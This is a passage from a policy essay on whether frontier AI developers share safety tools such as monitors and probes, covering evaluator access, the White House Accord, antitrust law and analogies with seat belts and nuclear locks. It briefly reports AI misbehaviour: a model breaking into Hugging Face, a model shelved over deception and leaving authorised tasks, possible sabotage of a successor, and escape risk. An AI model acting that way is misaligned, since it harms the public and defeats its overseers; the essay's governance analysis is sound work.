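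Access during development also lets evaluators look for problems that appear before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor while still in internal use. Many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and evaluators can't test those by questioning the model. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the examples are good.

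In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that the arrangement could be worse than useless. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those people. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Above all, METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. SE Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but the last objection still applies because the access remains voluntary.

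METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise Anthropic, which is some reason to trust it. Its independence matters most when the public can't see the evidence. Readers could check METR's complaints about the survey in the May review, but they mostly have to trust METR on the November assessment.

An evaluator who works with several developers could also compare their tools. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. METR said that none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But an evaluator who learned that one company had a much better monitor might not be free to tell the others.

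### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards, including internal monitoring and independent audits, and notes that Congress could legislate later. In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later.

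Auditors could make private safety claims more credible, particularly if they test a company's monitors on new attacks. But Gan notes that the Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies put more effort into safety. But even if all three companies in the model spent 25% of their computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe during a race would still be 54%, down from 75%.

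### What staff may tell outsiders

People who work on a private tool may know its weaknesses better than any auditor. Their freedom to discuss it became a subject of public dispute on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

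The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI hasn't published enough evidence for an outsider to decide between these accounts. A company can have good reasons to control how its staff share confidential information, even with an evaluator it works with. But whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators will learn less if employees become afraid to discuss a tool's failures with them.

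California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

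A developer could treat the workings of a tied tool as a trade secret, although SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers who can address them, but it doesn't give competitors any right to the tool.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers' own rules could show whether they expect to relax their safeguards if a rival gets ahead. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's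 and to share evidence that they were.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some safeguards would do society much good only if all relevant developers adopted them, and said its own use might depend on what the others did. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, described earlier, a delay depends on Anthropic having a significant lead or its rivals being equally careful.

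All three rely to some extent on marginal risk, which is the danger that a release adds to what already exists. This makes most sense for misuse. If a rival's unprotected model already gives attackers everything they want, a second model with the same abilities may help them very little. It makes less sense for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 10% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is

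1 − 0.9² = 19%

so the second release nearly doubles the risk, however careless the first developer was.

These clauses also connect private tools to the race. When a developer keeps a safety tool private, its rivals are more likely to have weak safeguards. That weakness could then allow OpenAI to relax its own requirements, give Google DeepMind a reason not to adopt some of its safeguards, and release Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors. The tool's owner could therefore loosen rules across the industry, including its own. OpenAI's conditions would limit this effect, since it would have to stay ahead of the rival on safety and show that it had. Sharing the tool would make it harder for any of the three developers to use a careless rival as an excuse.

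Employees already describe the pressure that these clauses are meant to cover. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They were describing competition in general, which would exist even if every company used the same safety tools.

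### Release decisions

A private test can speed up or delay a release, depending on the result. In the worked example, deploying now carries a 0.30 risk of disaster and waiting reduces it to 0.10. Suppose the 0.30 is an average, because the owner doesn't know whether it has a good model with a risk of 0.10 or a bad one with a risk of 0.50, and thinks the two equally likely. A test can tell them apart, and either model would have a risk of 0.10 after the wait. Deploying now is then worth

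- Good model: 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 200 = 70
- Bad model: 0.50 × 100 − 0.50 × 200 = −50

Waiting is worth 70 − 116q, as before, where q is the chance that the rival deploys first. The owner will therefore release a good model immediately if there is any chance of being beaten. It will hold back a bad one even if the rival is certain to go first, because releasing it is worth −50 and waiting is then worth −46. Without the test, the owner would deploy whichever model it had if q exceeded 52%. With the test, it releases half the time when q is one third, where it would otherwise have waited, and waits half the time when q is 60%, where it would otherwise have released.

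OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the second case. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. *The Wall Street Journal* reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without a new flagship for about a month longer than planned.

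This is the clearest recent case of safety testing affecting a release, and the testing delayed it. It is weaker evidence about tools tied to one developer's models. OpenAI ran the tests on its own unreleased model, which nobody else could test without its permission, but a rival could probably run similar tests on its own model. The result was also bad, so we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done with a private tool that made the model safer.

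The release of the first GPT-6 Astra in September neither supports nor weakens the central claim. Weaker monitoring didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the model. OpenAI might have waited if it had had no monitor at all, but no public information shows whether it would have. Google's probes are closer to the kind of tool the claim describes, but Google hasn't said that they changed a release date.

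An incident can do more than a safety tool to persuade a developer to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training, and soon afterwards he talked publicly about slowing AI development. Any developer might react the same way to such a scare, whether or not it has private tools.

Companies' announcements are also a biased record of release decisions. A company that delays a model for safety reasons can expect some praise for saying so, while one that releases a month early because it trusts a private monitor has little reason to mention it. Such early releases could be common and still leave little public evidence. Evaluators inside a company might be able to find them by comparing its planned release dates before and after it adopted a new tool.

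They would also need to look at internal use, which often starts well before release. Anthropic's August report covers a model it calls Model 2, which was then used only inside the company, and describes a review that takes place before staff can use a new model. A good private monitor could lead a developer to start using such a model for its own research weeks earlier, without changing the public release date.

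## How sharing safety tools has worked in practice

AI developers share a fair amount of safety work, but a competitor can rarely apply it directly to its own models. They publish methods, release test software and warn one another about threats. Some also work together, which raises questions under US antitrust law. The legal risk is much greater when companies agree to slow down than when one helps another build a monitor.

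### What passes between companies

When a developer publishes safety research, rivals get methods and findings, such as Google DeepMind's probe designs, but they still have to build tools that fit their own models. Open-source software gives them working tools, though these are mostly tests, such as Inspect and Petri, that need only black-box access. A developer can publish research and release software without an agreement with a rival.

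The Frontier Model Forum is a more private channel. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. This suggests that they share warnings and findings rather than finished tools. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very little is public about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement or whether it has made any model safer.

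Forum members seem to share little even when they have a selfish reason to cooperate. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and US developers accuse Chinese companies of using it to copy their models. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. But *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published by Just Security, quotes testimony that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. They would presumably be even slower to cooperate on a tool that mainly protects the public. Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, is not a member of the Forum, and neither is any smaller developer.

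OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and shared their findings. The tests covered only models that were already public, so the findings came too late to affect the first release of any model they tested. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have feared that including unreleased models would draw more attention from regulators.

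In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited airlines as an industry where competitors help each other on safety. The three companies have not said they exchange safety tools, and the only joint project anyone has described in detail is a standards body.

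The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun discussing the body before Amodei's September essay. They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and launch it by early 2027. Their model is FINRA, through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

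李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, describes plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up an AI safety organisation. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should keep their voluntary promises and accredit auditors. The founders have not decided whether it should test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that the organisation will keep competitors out, and one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much.

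If the plan goes ahead, companies would share incident reports and test standards more regularly than they do now. The plan would not require Google to help OpenAI build a probe.

### Why the law treats a shared method and a shared delay differently

Suppose Google helps OpenAI build a probe that catches requests for help with cyberattacks. The two companies go on competing, and OpenAI's customers get a safer model. Now suppose they also agree that neither will release its next model until both companies' probes work. Customers have to wait for both models, and no competitor has promised them anything in return.

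Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm, and they would probably judge the help with the probe this way. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the reason for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a promise to delay a release looks a lot like one.

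Arguing that the delay was for safety might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would hurt people who had no part in any transaction, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing that in court.

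The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the companies is the riskiest version. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that would make a pause credible, such as binding commitments, checks and penalties, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

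In the worked example, the owner waits if the rival credibly promises to wait, whether or not they share a tool.

Sharing a method can also cause legal trouble. Engineers comparing monitors might reveal when a model is due or what it costs to run, and competitors could use this to coordinate prices or releases. Companies can reduce the risk by leaving out commercial details, but someone has to check each exchange. The rules became less clear in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

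Even a small risk can put a company off, because a successful private plaintiff in an antitrust case recovers three times the harm. Suppose that helping a rival with a monitor is worth $40 million to a developer, and that its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing a case over $2 billion of harm. The expected damages are 1% of $6 billion, or $60 million, so the developer doesn't help. If it had to pay only for the actual harm, the expected damages would be $20 million and it would go ahead. (All these figures are invented.)

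The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm. It excludes agreements that restrict output, and it suits formal projects better than informal contact, such as a researcher calling a competitor about a newly found flaw.

How much antitrust law restricts joint safety work is disputed. Lehane said OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an analysis by Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also finds more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Antitrust law can't explain why a developer keeps a tool's design secret, since publishing it requires no agreement with anyone. It better explains why developers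 don't send engineers to help a rival fit the tool.

### The lawsuit and the proposed exemption

On 18 September 2026, three days after Lehane's disclosure, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

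The plaintiffs want governments to set binding safety rules, with public accountability, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*. No court has accepted their allegations. They will have to show that the companies had an agreement, because a company that slows down on its own doesn't break Section 1. The case is about slowing down, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat sharing a monitor, but it may still make company lawyers more cautious about both.

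Congress has a bill that would protect both. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July, before Amodei's essay. It lists the risks it covers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that people can no longer monitor or control. For these risks it would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

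- Companies could exchange information or assistance, which includes software, data and staff, without notifying anyone.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went.

Under the first provision, Google could send OpenAI a probe, the activations needed to translate it, and an engineer to help. The second would let the companies promise to wait, and they would have to give notice but would not need approval.

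Both provisions come with conditions. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. That should be easy to prove for a probe that detects cyberattacks, but harder for a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful. A filter that only stops a chatbot from embarrassing a bank wouldn't qualify. Recipients would have to use the tool for security and have internal controls that limit other uses. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, which might include sharing that led to enough risk compensation.

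The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) says in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* that the bill would cover agreements made through the Frontier Model Forum. The office lists Google among its supporters, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The bill's prospects are unclear. In mid-September, Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter who said it had become part of the annual defence bill, but gave any AI proposal slim odds of passing in 2026. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before negotiations, which suggests its place in the defence bill was no longer certain.

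Supporters of an antitrust exemption cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Their statement couldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims, so Congress passed an exemption in 2015. Just Security's article argues that AI needs a similar exemption. Its authors are not neutral, because their institute advised the sponsors on the bill, but their point about private lawsuits is sound, as the September case illustrates.

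They also give an example where sharing and slowing down are hard to separate. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but each would fear losing ground if it did so alone. An agreement between them would solve that problem but would also delay several competing products.

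Critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). If the leading companies all agree to slow down, each keeps its position and saves money.

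The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought technology might soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend guidance. A third wanted regulation instead, because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The question was about slowing down, so the answers are only weak evidence on whether a narrower exemption for sharing tools would be acceptable.

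Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state government could also make safety cooperation lawful under federal antitrust law. Federal courts generally allow this only if the state has a clear policy and actively supervises what the companies do, so a state would need staff who could judge a safety agreement. Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear, but he sees no sign that such a law is coming soon.

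### Crash data, seat belts and nuclear locks

Companies that build self-driving cars face a similar choice about whether to share records of crashes and near misses, which could help every company prepare for dangerous situations. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of such companies for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) and found that the companies rarely share these records. The data are expensive to prepare and contain knowledge about how to make a car safer, so even teams within one company can be reluctant to share them. The employees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that belonged to their company rather than to the public.

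This is good evidence that a company can treat safety knowledge as private property, though twelve interviews can't show how common this is. They also don't show that any company put cars on the road sooner because of its private data. US regulators have required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, but these reports are much less useful to a rival's engineers than the full sensor recordings.

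The comparison with car companies fails for disasters that would also harm a developer's competitors. After one of Cruise's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. Waymo, a competitor, kept expanding. A car company can survive a rival's accident and perhaps gain from it. An AI developer wouldn't gain from a rival's catastrophe that also hit its own staff and customers, so it has a stronger reason to share safety tools.

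Volvo's seat belt is the usual example of generosity. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point belt, which crosses the chest and lap, and the company introduced it in 1959. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it for free. It gave up licence fees, though nobody seems to know how much they would have earned it, and kept its reputation for safety. Volvo credits the belt with saving more than a million lives.

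The full benefit of free access to the seat belt design took decades and depended on laws requiring carmakers to install belts and people to wear them. The United States required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about one in seven American drivers wore a belt. Belt use rose a lot after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984.

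A safety tool tied to one developer's model would be harder to spread than Volvo's seat belt. Any carmaker could examine the belt and install something similar in its own cars, but a rival AI developer has to refit a probe to its own model and then check what the probe misses. A seat belt also protects the person who buys the car, but a tool for preventing disasters that affect many people mostly protects people other than the customer, so a developer could ignore a free design without losing sales.

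The closest parallel to sharing safety tools with a dangerous rival comes from nuclear weapons. Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. The United States began fitting them to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, and American officials described the idea publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. The United States stood to gain from safer Soviet weapons because an accidental Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. It was less willing to share the technology itself, and declined to give the locks to China in the 1990s or to Pakistan after 2001, though it gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its weapons.

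Jeffrey Ding compares such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and attributes much of the difference between them to the complexity of the technology. A government can share a simple safeguard by explaining the idea. Sharing a more complex one requires experts from both countries to work together and exchange know-how, which could reveal how the owner's weapons work. The receiving country may also distrust the technology. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable Pakistan's weapons.

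AI developers face much the same division. Google would lose little by publishing the design of its probes, but helping a rival fit them to its own models would require engineers from both companies to discuss the internals of unreleased models. The rival might also suspect Google of deliberately building blind spots into the tool. It could test a simple probe fairly thoroughly, but a large monitoring model would be harder to trust.

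But the United States wasn't selling its weapons to the public, so it lost no customers by making Soviet weapons safer, and antitrust law didn't apply. A lock also doesn't make a warhead more powerful, whereas some AI safety methods make models more useful. Finally, the Soviet Union already had its weapons, while a safety tool could persuade an AI developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

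### Which remedy loosens which tie

The obstacles in these cases roughly match the ties that keep an AI safety tool with one developer. Four remedies for those ties are already in use or under discussion.

| Remedy | Tie it loosens | What a rival would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | Secrecy | Staff, data and the will to rebuild the tool |
| Giving evaluators access to internals | Access, but only for evaluators | The tool itself |
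| Joint development | Technical fit and secrecy | A partner willing to reveal some of its work |
| Common technical standards | Technical fit | A reason to follow the standard |

Publishing methods is the cheapest way to share safety tools and carries the least antitrust risk. It works best when a rival already wants the tool and has people who can build it. A small developer may lack the engineers or the realistic examples of attacks needed to build it. A careless developer may have both and still not build it, and a tool's owner has most reason to fear this kind of rival. Publication may therefore do little to weaken the pre-emption argument, even if it makes most of the industry safer.

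METR's evaluators inside Anthropic can check whether a monitor works, and their conclusions could correct a rival's false belief that it has fallen far behind. But they can't share the monitor with other developers. At most, they might be able to warn another developer about a kind of attack that defeats most monitors.

Developing safety tools jointly could make them less dependent on one developer's models from the start. If several developers trained a set of interpretability features together, as researchers have done with four small models, each would own a tool that already worked on its own model. Felstead's 2025 paper also suggests that companies build models together for testing safety methods, and pool computing power so that smaller developers can run tests that need a lot of it. The law on joint research gives such projects some protection. The main difficulty is probably commercial,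 because the partners would have to disclose facts about their models that they now hide even from most evaluators.

A technical standard could specify a common format for activations or a fixed set of anchor texts, so that one company's probe would run on another's model with little extra work. Nobody appears to be writing such a standard for frontier models, and the planned Standards Authority would focus on tests, incident reports and auditors.

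Standards can also specify a result instead of a method. For example, a standard might require a monitor to catch 95% of a fresh set of attacks written by an outside evaluator. Each developer could meet it with a probe, a text monitor or something new, and none would have to reveal how its tool worked. A careless rival could still ignore a voluntary standard. A legal requirement would apply to that rival too, as seat belt laws eventually applied to drivers who didn't wear their belts.
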